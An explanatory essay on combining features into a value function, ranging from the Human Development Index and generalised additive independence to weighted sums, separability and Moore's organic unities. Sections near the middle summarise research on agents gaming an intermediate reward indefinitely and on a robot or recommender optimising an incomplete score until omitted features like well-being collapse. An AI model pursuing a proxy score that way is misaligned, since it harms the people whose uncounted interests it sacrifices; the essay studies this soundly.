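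The Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries, moved along this scale in 2010. It combines three scores for life expectancy, education and income, each between 0 and 1. Until then it used their arithmetic mean, and since then it has used the geometric mean. For a country that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the choice makes a clear difference:

| Mean | p | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
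| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.70 |
| Geometric | 0 | 0.62 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.54 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.30 |

Suppose an index averages three scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. With the arithmetic mean, raising any score by 0.1 raises the index by 0.033. With the geometric mean, raising the lowest score to 0.4 adds 0.063, while raising one of the others to 1 adds only 0.022.

A power mean with p below 1 makes every pair of features complements, because an improvement in one score counts for more when the others are higher. So it can't fit the novel's table any better than the multiplicative form can. It also requires the features to share a scale. To use the minimum, a writer has to decide whether two stars from reviewers is a lower score than 5 out of 10 for beauty, which a sum doesn't require. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) identifies this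 need to compare scores across features as the drawback of a broad family of formulas that combine separate scores.

Ranking by geometric mean depends on where each scale starts, though not on its units. Suppose one novel gets 2 stars and a beauty score of 9, and another gets 4 stars and a beauty score of 4. The products are 18 and 16, so the first novel ranks higher. But the lowest possible rating is 1 star, and a writer might reasonably count that as 0. The products are then 1 × 9 = 9 and 3 × 4 = 12, so the second novel ranks higher. Moving the starting point wouldn't affect a ranking by sums, because it would take the same amount off both totals.

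The economist Martin Ravallion criticised the new Human Development Index for the trade-offs it implied. He calculated how much income would make up for a lost year of life expectancy, and found that the revision had greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. A little economic growth could raise a poor country's index even if its health system was collapsing.

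We can reproduce the problem with two imaginary countries that each score 0.9 for both life expectancy and education. One scores 0.3 for income and the other 0.9. In recent years the index has measured life expectancy on a scale from 20 to 85 years, and income by its logarithm on a scale from $100 to $75,000 a person, so the two income scores correspond to about $730 and $38,700.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
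| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor country: income equal to one year of life expectancy | about $75 | about $25 |
| Rich country: income equal to one year of life expectancy | about $4,000 | about $4,000 |

Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who worked on the 2010 index, replied that these amounts are not values of life. The index is meant to measure people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, and an extra dollar expands these less in a rich country than in a poor one. It therefore takes more dollars to match a year of life in a rich country, without the year being worth more.

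That explains the gap in the first column well, which comes from taking the logarithm of income. It is less convincing about the fall from $75 to $25, which comes from the geometric mean. To defend that fall, someone has to hold that longer lives contribute less to human development where people are poor. Ravallion favoured raising each score to a power between 0 and 1 and adding the results, which he thought could avoid most of the trouble while still giving more credit for improving a low score. This value function is additive with diminishing returns, so concern about low scores doesn't by itself require features to interact.

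### Letting each pair interact in its own way

A formula needs more than one constant to fit a writer who has both complements and substitutes. The *multilinear form* has a separate constant for every combination of features. Bacchus and Grove's condition for it is that each single feature is utility independent of all the others, though groups of features don't have to be.

Let r, s and b be 1 if the novel has good reviews, high sales and beauty, and 0 otherwise. The novel's table then becomes

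v = 3r + 4s + 5b − 2rs + 3rb

The constants for sales with beauty and for all three features together are 0, so those terms drop out. With yes-or-no features, the condition is easy to meet, because it requires only that each feature always improves the novel. When the features have more levels, r, s and b become scores between 0 and 1, and the condition is harder to meet, because the curve for sales can stretch or shrink as the book becomes more beautiful but can't change shape.

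Three features can have seven constants, the eight features of the health index can have 255, and ten features can have 1,023. The writer needs some way to know in advance that most of the constants are 0.

*Generalised additive independence*, which Fishburn introduced in 1967, provides one. The value function is a sum over *groups* of features, and a feature can belong to more than one group. In the novel's table, reviews interact with both sales and beauty, but sales and beauty don't interact with each other. This suggests two groups that share reviews:

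v = f(reviews, sales) + g(reviews, beauty)

The function f scores reviews and sales. It is 0 for neither, 3 for reviews alone, 4 for sales alone and 5 for both. The function g scores reviews and beauty. It is 0 for neither, 5 for beauty alone and 8 for both. It is also 0 for reviews alone, because f already counts the separate value of reviews.

| Features present | f(reviews, sales) | g(reviews, beauty) | Total |
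| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviews | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sales | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Beauty | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Reviews and sales | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Reviews and beauty | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Sales and beauty | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| All three | 5 | 8 | 13 |

The totals match all eight of the writer's values. Unlike the best-fitting sum, this formula makes no errors.

The split works because sales and beauty are additively independent once we hold reviews fixed. Among well-reviewed novels, a coin flip between having both sales and beauty and having neither is worth (13 + 3)/2 = 8, and so is a coin flip between having only one and having only the other, since (5 + 11)/2 = 8. Among badly reviewed novels, both flips are worth 4.5. Bacchus and Grove call this *conditional additive independence* and prove that it holds exactly when such a split exists.

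With more features, they represent the interactions as a graph. Each feature is a dot, and a line joins two dots unless their features are additively independent when all the others are fixed. Each group in the sum is a set of dots that are all joined to one another, and to which no other dot can be added without breaking that rule. For the novel, lines join reviews to sales and reviews to beauty, so there are two groups. If the writer also placed extra value on novels with all three features, sales and beauty would interact whenever the reviews were good. A third line would then join them, leaving a single group of three features, and every combination of the three would need its own score.

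When lines are missing, the saving can be large. If each feature has five levels and the worst outcome is worth 0, these are the numbers that the writer has to supply:

| | Sum | Overlapping pairs | No special form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three features, two pairs | 12 | 44 | 124 |
| Ten features in a chain of nine pairs | 40 | 184 | 9,765,624 |

In the chain, the first feature interacts with the second, the second with the third, and so on.

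Groups can also represent preferences that neither a sum nor a product can. Grabisch and Labreuche give the example of a school that marks students in mathematics, physics and languages. If a student has 40 in mathematics, the school prefers 90 in physics and 60 in languages to the reverse, because it wants some strength in science. If the student has 80 in mathematics, it prefers 60 in physics and 90 in languages. The trade-off between physics and languages depends on mathematics, so mathematics could share one group with physics and another with languages, just as reviews share one group with sales and another with beauty. The direction of a preference can also change within a group, as when a diner prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish.

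This flexibility makes the separate terms hard to interpret. The writer could move the 3 points for reviews from f to g without changing any total. Then f would be 0 for neither feature, 0 for reviews, 4 for sales and 2 for both, while g would be 0, 3, 5 and 8. Good reviews would still improve a bestseller by 1, because g rises by 3 as f falls by 2, but anyone who looked only at the new f would think they made it worse.

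Grabisch and Labreuche stress that for this reason the terms have no fixed meaning of their own. They also prove that the sum can always be written so that no term is negative and none falls when a feature improves, provided that no term involves more than two features, each feature has a limited number of levels, and a better level never makes the outcome worse. Only the first version of f and g has this property, so it is the better one to show to the writer.

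Engel and Wellman used simulated auctions, in which suppliers compete over a product's features as well as its price, to test how much can be lost by leaving out interactions. They generated random preferences with overlapping groups of features and found the closest additive approximations. Under most circumstances, the auctions produced significantly more total gain for buyers and sellers when the formula included the groups. Engel and Wellman built interactions into the preferences, so the result shows the loss from ignoring interactions that exist, but not how often real buyers have such preferences.

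### Making a sum by changing the features

The writer can also keep a plain sum and change the list of features. The earlier feature "deserved praise", worth 3 when a novel is both beautiful and well-reviewed, accounts for one interaction. A new feature, "well-reviewed and bestselling", worth −2, accounts for the other. A novel that is beautiful, well-reviewed and bestselling then scores 3 + 4 + 5 + 3 − 2 = 13, as it should.

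This method always works if the writer adds enough features. The writer gives each combination of features its own term, equal to the value of the combination minus all the terms for the smaller combinations inside it. The term for a pair is its interaction, and the term for all three features is the triple interaction. The value of any novel is then the sum of the terms for the combinations it contains. Mathematicians call these terms the *Möbius transform* of the value function.

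Even a strange value function can be written as a sum if we count combinations of features as features themselves. A writer might want a novel to have an odd number of three good features, and value it at 1 if it has one or three of them and at 0 if it has none or two. We can give each single feature a term of 1, each pair a term of −2 and the full set a term of 4. A novel with two features then scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and one with all three scores 3 − 6 + 4 = 1. The single features still don't have independent values, because adding one raises or lowers the novel's value depending on how many it already has.

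The lottery test also rules nothing out if every combination counts as a feature. Two lotteries with the same chances for each feature must then give every combination the same chance, so they are the same lottery, and everyone is indifferent between a lottery and itself.

The claim that a goal is a sum has content only if the list of features is fixed. We can measure how much content it has by counting the values we can predict from it. If we set the value of the worst novel at 0, we have seven other values to explain.

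| Features on the list | Numbers the writer supplies | Values the sum predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, sales, beauty | 3 | 4 |
| The same, plus the two pairs that interact | 5 | 2 |
| Every combination | 7 | 0 |

The list in the middle row predicts that a beautiful bestseller is worth 9 and that a novel with all three features is worth 13. If the writer valued the novel with all three at 15, the prediction would be wrong. The writer could then add "reviews, sales and beauty together" as a feature worth 2, but if such additions are allowed, no answer could show that the sum is wrong. Anyone who claims that features add up should therefore settle the list before looking at the values of the combinations.

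A new feature is more useful when it replaces old ones. For example, the writer who wants reviews and sales only for the fame they bring can take both off the list and score fame on a single curve. If the value of beauty doesn't depend on fame, the scores for beauty and fame can be added. The shorter list also gives a new prediction, that 16 units of fame from a film adaptation would be worth 4, the same as the 16 units from high sales. The writer can check this by asking whether a film without the sales would be as good as the sales without a film.

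## Choosing the best outcome once the score is fixed

A writer with a formula that values every possible novel correctly still has to find the best novel they can produce. If the formula is a sum, maximising each feature separately works only if the level of one feature never limits the levels available for the others.

Suppose the values of the three features add up, with good reviews worth 3, high sales worth 4 and beauty worth 5, and the writer has time for one of two projects. A thriller would get good reviews and high sales, for a total of 7. An experimental novel would be beautiful but have neither, for a total of 5. Maximising each feature separately would require a novel with all three, worth 12, which neither project would produce. If the writer pursued only the most valuable feature, they would choose the experimental novel, which is worth 2 less than the thriller. To find the better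 project, the writer has to compare the totals.

Features limit one another mainly because they compete for the same time and money. One feature can also cause another, so changing the first changes the second even if the writer doesn't want it to.

### How reviews, prizes and sales affect one another

Good reviews help sell books, but how much they help depends on the author. Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010), in *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity*, studied weekly American sales of 244 hardcover novels published between 2001 and 2003 and given full-length reviews in the *New York Times*. They picked out the sentences in each review that expressed an opinion, scored them one at a time in random order, and called the review negative if fewer than half were positive. They measured how each novel's sales changed in the week after its review rather than comparing these novels with unreviewed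 ones, because the newspaper may choose books that would have sold well anyway.

Good reviews raised sales by between 32% and 52%. Bad reviews cut sales by about 15% for authors with at least ten earlier books, but raised them by 45% for authors with at most one. The researchers argue that a bad review makes people think less of a book but also tells them that it exists, which matters more when the author is unknown. They tested this in an experiment where 137 people read a review of either a John Grisham thriller or an invented book. After a delay, the bad review made people less likely to say they would buy the Grisham thriller but more likely to say they would buy the invented book.

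The two estimates for bad reviews are imprecise. Neither is significant at the 5% level, and the one for established authors comes from only 23 books. The difference between the two estimates is significant, though, so the evidence that the effect depends on the author is stronger than the evidence for its size in either group.

For new authors, a good review raised sales by about 41%, almost the same as a bad review did. A new writer who spends six months improving a book that the newspaper will review anyway may therefore get better reviews but few extra sales. An established writer who does the same could get better reviews and more sales. The two writers might have good reason to make different choices even if they value reviews and sales in the same way.

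The effect on sales may also be brief. Reimers and Waldfogel (2019) used daily Amazon sales ranks for thousands of the top-selling books of 2018. They estimated that a *New York Times* review raised sales by 78% in the first five days but by only 3.9% overall.

Winning a prize can raise a book's sales but lower readers' opinions of it. Kovács and Sharkey (2014), in *The Paradox of Publicity*, compared Goodreads reviews of 64 English-language books in 32 pairs. In each pair, one book had won a major award, such as the Booker Prize, and the other had been a finalist for one. The sample contained 38,817 reviews, according to Flood (2014), in *Literary Prizes Make Books Less Popular, Study Finds*. The winners attracted more readers after the announcement, but their ratings fell. The newspaper Dawn reported a fall of about a quarter of a point over two years, on a scale from 1 to 5, while the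 finalists kept their high ratings.

One reason is that a prize attracts people who don't usually like that kind of book. The researchers checked this by using each reader's past ratings of similar books to predict how much that reader would like the new one (Chicago Booth Review, 2014). Before the announcement, the predicted ratings were the same for winners and losers. Afterwards they were lower for the winners, which suggests that the audience had changed. Popularity itself may also put some readers off. The negative effect of winning disappeared once the researchers accounted for both the change in readers' tastes and the rise in popularity.

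A later study of the Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize, supports the same conclusion. In *Experts, Information, Reviews, and Coordination*, Lagios and Méon (2024) used the committee's votes to estimate the effect of winning. Winning increased sales, especially for books that had sold few copies before, and also made Amazon reviews more likely to be negative. In the working-paper version, they estimated the increase in sales at 350%.

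These figures suggest what a prize might be worth to a writer who gives reviews, measured by readers' ratings, a weight of 30 and sales a weight of 40, with the bent sales curve from earlier. If winning lowers the rating by a quarter of a point on a four-point range, the writer loses about 2 points of value. If it also raises sales by 350%, from 5,000 copies to 22,500, the sales score rises from 10 points to about 27.5. The gain is much larger than the loss, so the writer should be delighted to win, although someone whose only job was to protect the ratings would turn the prize down.

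Giving a feature extra credit for causing another can count the same good twice, as the first section showed. An optimiser can make this mistake much worse, because it may pursue the cause and never get to the effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent tries to maximise its average reward over time. Reaching its real goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then has to spend a very long time in a state with no reward. The agent also passes through a useful intermediate state, and the designer mistakenly gives that state a reward of M/20. If M is 100 and the agent can reach the goal once every 100 periods, pursuing the goal earns an average of about 1 per period. Staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per period, so the agent stays there forever.

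### Dividing twelve months between two features

Suppose a writer has twelve months to divide between two features, with *a* months for the first and *b* for the second. Each month raises a feature by one unit. The best division depends on how the writer values the result:

| Value | Best a | Best b | Value of the best division | Value of 6 and 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3a + 2b | 12 | 0 | 36 | 30 |
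| 3√a + 2√b | 8.3 | 3.7 | 12.5 | 12.2 |
| ab | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

In the first row, moving a month from the second feature to the first loses 2 and gains 3. This is true of every month, because each unit always takes one month and marginal utility is fixed in the strict sense, meaning it doesn't depend on the level of any feature, including its own. So the writer should keep moving months until the second feature has none left.

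The first feature would get all twelve months even if its advantage were tiny, as with 3a + 2.9b. If the 2.9 rose to 3.1, all twelve would go to the second feature instead. A small error in a weight can therefore reverse the whole plan, but the writer would lose little. If the true formula is 3a + 2.9b, putting all twelve months into the second feature gives 34.8 instead of 36.

In the second row, each feature has diminishing returns. The marginal utility of the first feature is 3/(2√a) and that of the second is 1/√b. These must be equal at the best division, since otherwise the writer could gain by moving a little time from one feature to the other. They are equal when a is 2.25 times b, which gives 8.3 months to the first feature and 3.7 to the second. This value function is still additive, so a plan can be balanced even if the features don't interact.

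In the third row, moving d months away from an even split gives (6 + d)(6 − d) = 36 − d², so any move lowers the value. Weighting the features doesn't change the best split, because (3a)(2b) = 6ab. The sum log a + log b is also highest at 6 and 6, since it ranks the divisions in the same order as the product. So we can't tell from someone's even split whether the features interact for them.

Whether each extra unit takes the same amount of work matters as much as constant marginal utility. Suppose the writer's value is linear, with 3 points for each unit of the first feature and 2 for each unit of the second, but *a* months of work on the first produce only √a units and *b* months on the second only √b, perhaps because early drafts improve a book more than late ones. The value of a division is then 3√a + 2√b, and the best plan is the balanced one in the second row.

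A sum with diminishing returns also makes the work easier to share. If a different person manages each feature, the writer can give them both a minimum number of points that each month must add. Each person takes months until another would add less than the minimum. With a minimum of 0.6, they take 6.25 and 2.8 months, leaving about three of the twelve unused. If the writer lowers it to 0.52, they use all twelve and arrive at the best division, although neither knows what the other is doing. This wouldn't work with the product, because a month spent on the first feature adds *b*, so the person managing it needs to know how much time the second is getting.

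### What a weighted sum can't select

Suppose the writer has three finished drafts that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for reviews and beauty. Neither of the first two *dominates* the third, meaning that neither is at least as good on both features and better on one, so the third can't be ruled out in advance on that ground.

No weighted sum will choose the balanced draft, however. If reviews have a weight of w and beauty a weight of 1 − w, the three drafts score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The first two scores add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. A balanced draft therefore has to score at least 5 on each feature to have a chance. For example, a draft with scores of (6, 6) would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

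This problem arises because the score is linear in each feature. Some nonlinear additive functions do choose the balanced draft. For example, √x + √y gives it 2 + 2 = 4 and gives each of the others about 3.16. The product and the minimum choose it too. A writer who prefers the balanced draft therefore can't express that preference by adjusting the weights of a linear score. They can use a different formula, or require at least 3 on each feature before comparing totals, which leaves only the balanced draft.

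Engineers meet this problem when they use weighted sums to find the possible compromises between two goals, such as making a part light and making it strong. They try many weights and record the best design for each. The mathematicians Indraneel Das and John Dennis showed in 1997 why this can give a poor picture of the options. If we plot the best available combinations on a graph, a weighted sum can't reach any that lie in a dent in the curve, as the draft at (4, 4) does. Even without dents, evenly spaced weights needn't give evenly spaced designs. In the extreme case of the twelve months, if we vary the first feature's weight from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the best division gives that feature 0 months at four of the weights and 12 months at another four, and at 0.5 every division is equally good.

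Whether the dent matters depends on whether the writer can mix the options. Someone who will write many books can alternate between the two extreme kinds and average (5, 5) a book, which beats (4, 4) on both features. If the writer cares only about these averages, the balanced draft is a mistake, and choosing by the weighted sum correctly rules it out. A writer with only one book to publish can't average the two kinds this way.

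### Choosing between groups and then within them

When there are many features, people often simplify the choice by making it in two stages. A household first decides how much to spend on food and how much on clothes, and then decides which food and clothes to buy. A writer might divide the twelve months between writing the book and promoting it, and then plan each part separately.

The second stage works if the best way to use a group's time doesn't depend on what happens outside the group. This is true if each group is preferentially independent of the rest, which economists call *weak separability*. The value function then has the form F(g₁, g₂), where g₁ depends only on the features in the first group and g₂ only on those in the second. F doesn't have to be a sum, so the value of raising g₁ can depend on g₂.

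For example, let x and y be the months spent on plot and prose, and let z and t be the months spent on contacting reviewers and on advertising. Suppose that

v = √(xy) × (2√z + √t)

With m months for writing, the best plan is to spend half on plot and half on prose, whatever the promotion plan, which makes the first factor m/2. With n months for promotion, the best plan is to spend four fifths of them on reviewers, which makes the second factor √(5n). The writer then only has to divide the twelve months between writing and promotion. The best split is 8 and 4, so plot and prose get 4 months each, reviewers get 3.2 and advertising gets 0.8. This solves a problem with four unknowns in three easy steps, even though better writing makes promotion more valuable.

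The features have to be grouped correctly. Suppose the writer with the eight values from earlier hires a publicist to look after reviews and sales, and the publicist can secure only one of them. The writer prefers sales to reviews if the novel is plain, but reviews to sales if it is beautiful, so a publicist who doesn't know which it is could lose 2 points by choosing sales. Grouping reviews with beauty would be safer, because whether sales are high or low, the writer ranks having neither lowest, followed by reviews alone, beauty alone and both.

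The first stage can be harder for a shopper than for this writer. The writer has only one resource to divide, and can work out the most value each group could produce from any number of months. A shopper faces a different price for every good, so the value of spending £50 on food depends on the price of every food. Gorman showed in 1959 that a shopper can set the budgets using one average price for each group only if the shopper's preferences meet stronger conditions than weak separability.

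Economists often explain why people choose in two stages by assuming weak separability. Pretnar and co-authors described in 2021 how limited attention could instead produce this behaviour. Ten features with five levels each have nearly ten million combinations, while two separate groups of five have only 3,125 each. Someone might therefore choose in stages because it takes less work, even if it sometimes leads to a worse choice. If so, a household's separate budgets for food and clothes are weak evidence that its preferences are separable.

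### When the score leaves a feature out

So far, the score has included everything the writer cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens when it doesn't. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and gives a robot a score that depends on only some of them. The person always prefers more of each feature, and the score always rises with each feature it includes. A shared limit on resources keeps the features from all increasing indefinitely, and giving up some of one always makes room for more of another. Each feature has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world until the score is as high as possible.

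Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that feature a little and using the freed resources to raise a feature the score includes.

Maximising only one feature isn't always bad. Suppose the writer values the twelve months at 3a + 2b but asks an assistant to maximise only *a*. The assistant spends all twelve months on the first feature, as the writer would have done anyway. If the true value is 3√a + 2√b, the same instruction gives 10.4 instead of the best possible 12.5. The loss is limited because the second feature can't get less than zero months.

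The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. Optimisation will eventually bring the outcome below any level of value we name, as long as the floor for an omitted feature is low enough. This holds for every incomplete score if and only if, for any level of value, pushing the features far enough in any direction makes the outcome either impossible or worse than that level. For instance, a writer might leave money out of the score and hire an agent who can borrow in the writer's name. The agent keeps paying for editing and publicity that bring smaller and smaller improvements, while the debt grows without limit.

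Additivity doesn't prevent this problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give four conditions that are together sufficient for the second theorem to apply: the person's value function is a sum, the resource constraint is also a sum, each further unit of a feature uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as a feature increases. The function 3a + 2b fails the last condition when each unit of a feature uses a constant amount of resources, which is why leaving out *b* did no harm.

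The paper's main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four features, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, with the other two in between, and the designers choose to include only revenue and engagement in the score. Suppose the site starts at 1 for each of these and 7 for diversity and well-being, and that no feature can fall below 0:

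| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the incomplete score and the true value rise together, because the site has too little revenue and engagement. Someone who checked the results halfway would see both still rising. But the score keeps rising after the true value starts to fall, and the site ends up worse than it began.

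One remedy is to make the robot keep the omitted features as they are, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. This is difficult in practice because the person may not be able to list those features. Another remedy is to change the score regularly so that it always includes the features where a unit of resources currently does the most good. This works for small steps, but only if the robot doesn't waste resources. If it may waste them, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

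Combining the remedies can reach the best outcome. At each step, the person lets the robot trade only between the feature where resources do the most good and the one where they do the least, while everything else stays fixed. On the website, the robot could first trade revenue against diversity, changing their values from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, since 1² + 7² = 5² + 5². Doing the same with engagement and well-being brings all four features to 5. The true value rises from 16 to 18 and then to 20, although the score never includes more than two features.

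The model is pessimistic in assuming that the robot can always gain by sacrificing an omitted feature. The theorems describe cases where the features only compete, but features sometimes rise together. If good reviews bring an established author more sales, a robot that optimizes only for reviews may increase sales too.

### Combining several rewards when training language models

Developers of language models face a practical version of this problem. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a request, each answer receives a number called a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. If a good answer has to meet several criteria, the developers must combine them into one reward.

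*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of scoring answers to questions in medicine and science. Each question had a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria. In the first method, a judging model checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted sum of the results divided by the total weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and criteria about avoiding common mistakes 0.9. In the second, the judging model read the whole answer with the checklist and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10.

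The weighted sum can go wrong when a single error ruins an answer. Suppose a medical question has two essential criteria with a weight of 1 each, plus an important criterion and an optional one whose weights add up to 1. An answer that meets only the two essential criteria scores 2/3. So does an answer that meets everything except one essential criterion, such as giving the correct dose. A judge who reads the whole answer can treat the wrong dose as ruining it.

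Gunjal and colleagues found that the single mark gave the strongest results overall and described fixed weighted sums as potentially "brittle". The single mark improved scores on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations, by up to 31% compared with marking answers without a checklist, but that figure doesn't measure its advantage over the weighted sum. We can't tell whether the single mark did better than the weighted sum because the criteria interact, since the two methods also differ in how the judge reads the answers.

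The importance labels seem to have mattered little. In a smaller experiment, a model trained with them scored 37.2% and one trained without them scored 38.8%. Using only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. As with Dawes's predictions, including the right features mattered more than weighting them precisely.

An experiment on creative writing gives a clearer comparison. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, trained models to write well while obeying constraints such as word limits. One model scored each draft's quality, and another checked whether the draft met every constraint. The weighted sum was the average of these two scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The alternative was the quality score, minus a penalty if the draft broke a constraint. The penalty was always large enough to bring the draft below its group's average. In one example, three drafts score 19 in total, and one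 that scores 8 breaks a constraint. A penalty of 4 lowers its score to 4, which is below the group's new average of 5.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The quality column shows how often a judging model preferred Qwen's writing to a strong reference text, and the other columns show Qwen's results on two tests of following instructions.

| Reward | Quality | ComplexBench | IFEval |
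| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Quality only | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraints only | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| Penalty | 9.3% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| Penalty, with uninformative groups removed | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Training on quality alone made the model worse at following instructions, as we would expect when the reward omits something that competes with the features it includes. The penalty did better than the average on all three measures. The fifth row gives the fairest comparison, because the last row also includes a change in which groups of drafts the model learned from. With that change, the penalty beat the average in 15 of 16 comparisons across four models. The exception was the ComplexBench score of the only DeepSeek model tested, which was 52.4% with the penalty and 53.9% with the average.

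Averaging the constraint score with the quality score never ranks a draft that breaks the constraints above one that meets them, because the first gets at most 0.5 and the second at least 0.5. The average failed because this kind of training compares each draft's reward with the mean reward of its group. Suppose three drafts break a constraint and have quality scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, while a fourth meets the constraints and has a quality score of 0.4. Their rewards are 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.7, with a mean of about 0.39. The first draft's reward is above the mean, so training makes drafts like it more likely even though it broke a constraint.

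A writer choosing among finished novels needs only a score that ranks them correctly, but the sizes of the differences also matter for a model that learns from differences in reward. Liao and colleagues tested only equal weights. Giving the constraints a weight of 0.8 would change the four rewards to 0.18, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.88, and the three drafts that break the constraints would then all fall below the average of about 0.31.

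## Judging claims that a whole is worth more than its parts

We can ask the writer whether good reviews are worth more to them when the novel is beautiful. But asking people can't settle whether knowledge is worth more in a life where the person enjoys having it, because the life they would choose may not be the better one. Philosophers therefore compare imagined cases and judge for themselves how good each one is.

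### Organic unities

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed the principle of organic unities, which says that we shouldn't assume the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. For example, he thought that a person's awareness of a beautiful object has great value, although the object has little or none if nobody is aware of it. Awareness alone can't account for the difference, because awareness of dull things is worth very little.

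To find the value of a part, Moore imagined it existing alone. Suppose this method gives 1 for the object, 1 for awareness and 10 for the two together. The interaction is then 10 − 1 − 1 = +8.

In *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, Hurka (1998) distinguishes two ways to explain the extra 8. On the "holistic" reading, which was Moore's, each part keeps its value when it enters the whole, and the whole adds a further value. On the "conditionality" reading, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard has defended, the parts themselves change value.

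| Reading | Object | Awareness | Added by the whole | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holistic | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Conditionality | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

Hurka shows that the two readings can always give the same total. Which reading is right therefore doesn't matter to someone who wants to score features separately, because on either one they can't work out the 10 from the values the parts have on their own.

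The readings describe some cases differently. Suppose someone enjoys watching a stranger suffer, and the enjoyment makes the situation worse by 3. On the holistic reading, the pleasure might be worth +2, like any other pleasure of that strength, and its combination with the suffering −5. On the conditionality reading, the pleasure itself is worth −3, a view that will appeal to anyone who sees nothing good in a sadist's pleasure.

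*Are there organic unities?* (Dancy 2003) uses the link between values and reasons to argue that even a thing's intrinsic value can vary with its context. *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007) uses the same link to defend Moore, and adds that letting values vary introduces more of them than necessary. Judgements about total value can't settle which side is right.

Moore's example depends on the sizes of differences in value, but the philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave one that needs only a ranking. Suppose that contemplating a beautiful painting is slightly better than contemplating beautiful music. If someone is also going to contemplate a second painting exactly like the first, adding the music seems better than adding the first painting, because it provides variety. A sum can't produce both rankings, because the second painting would add the same amount to both totals.

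### Checking that the parts are the same

Some apparent organic unities involve only means. *The Significance of Value Additivity* mentions a knife and fork, which are very useful together but of limited use separately. The pair is a better means to eating dinner, but this doesn't show that the things we want for their own sake interact.

Valuing the wrong part is a harder mistake to notice. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that pleasure and knowledge might each have little or no value alone, but a lot when a person has knowledge and strongly wants or enjoys it. Hurka (2019) argues in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* that someone who reads poetry while enjoying a piece of chocolate doesn't get the extra value, because the pleasure has to be in the poetry, for its own sake. This is therefore the kind of pleasure whose separate value we should judge.

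Hurka gives the example of Aristotle, whose beliefs about physics were largely false. If Aristotle enjoyed what he thought was his knowledge of the laws of motion, he had the right kind of pleasure without the knowledge. Hurka thinks this pleasure was significantly good, even if the pleasure of chocolate has little value. Hurka also considers achievement without pleasure in it, imagining that Picasso painted only for money and would have counted blades of grass if that had paid better. He thinks Picasso's life would still have been considerably better than if Picasso had earned the same money counting grass.

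Suppose reading poetry with enjoyment is worth 10. If reading it without enjoyment is worth 2, and we value the pleasure at 1, like the pleasure of chocolate, the combination seems to add 7. But if reading is worth 5 even without enjoyment, and pleasure in poetry is worth 5 even when the person is mistaken about having read any, the parts already total 10 and the combination adds nothing. Hurka argues that the cases that seemed to show extra value no longer clearly do so, though he doesn't rule it out.

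People may also believe in organic unities because a life with only pleasure or only knowledge seems worse than a mixed one. Diminishing returns can explain this even if the value of each doesn't depend on the amount of the other. If the value of a life is √pleasure + √knowledge, 100 units of pleasure alone are worth 10, while 50 units of each are worth about 14.1.

Hurka describes a "balancing" view on which a good is relatively more valuable to someone who has less of it, and notes that an immense amount of one good could still make up for the absence of another. With the square roots, just 200 units of pleasure match the mixed life. Anyone who thinks that no amount of pleasure would be enough needs a different formula, which could still be a sum if the value of pleasure has a ceiling.

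### Comparisons that change one feature

Moral philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. In a well-known pair of cases from James Rachels (1975), one man drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. The other man intends to do the same but finds that the child has slipped and is already drowning, so he just watches. Rachels thought the second man behaved no better than the first, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die.

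Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, calls this kind of reasoning a contrast argument. It has four steps:

1. The two cases are alike except that one is a killing and the other is letting someone die.
2. The two acts are equally wrong, so the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter here.
3. If a feature makes a difference anywhere, it makes a difference everywhere.
4. So killing is never in itself worse than letting someone die.

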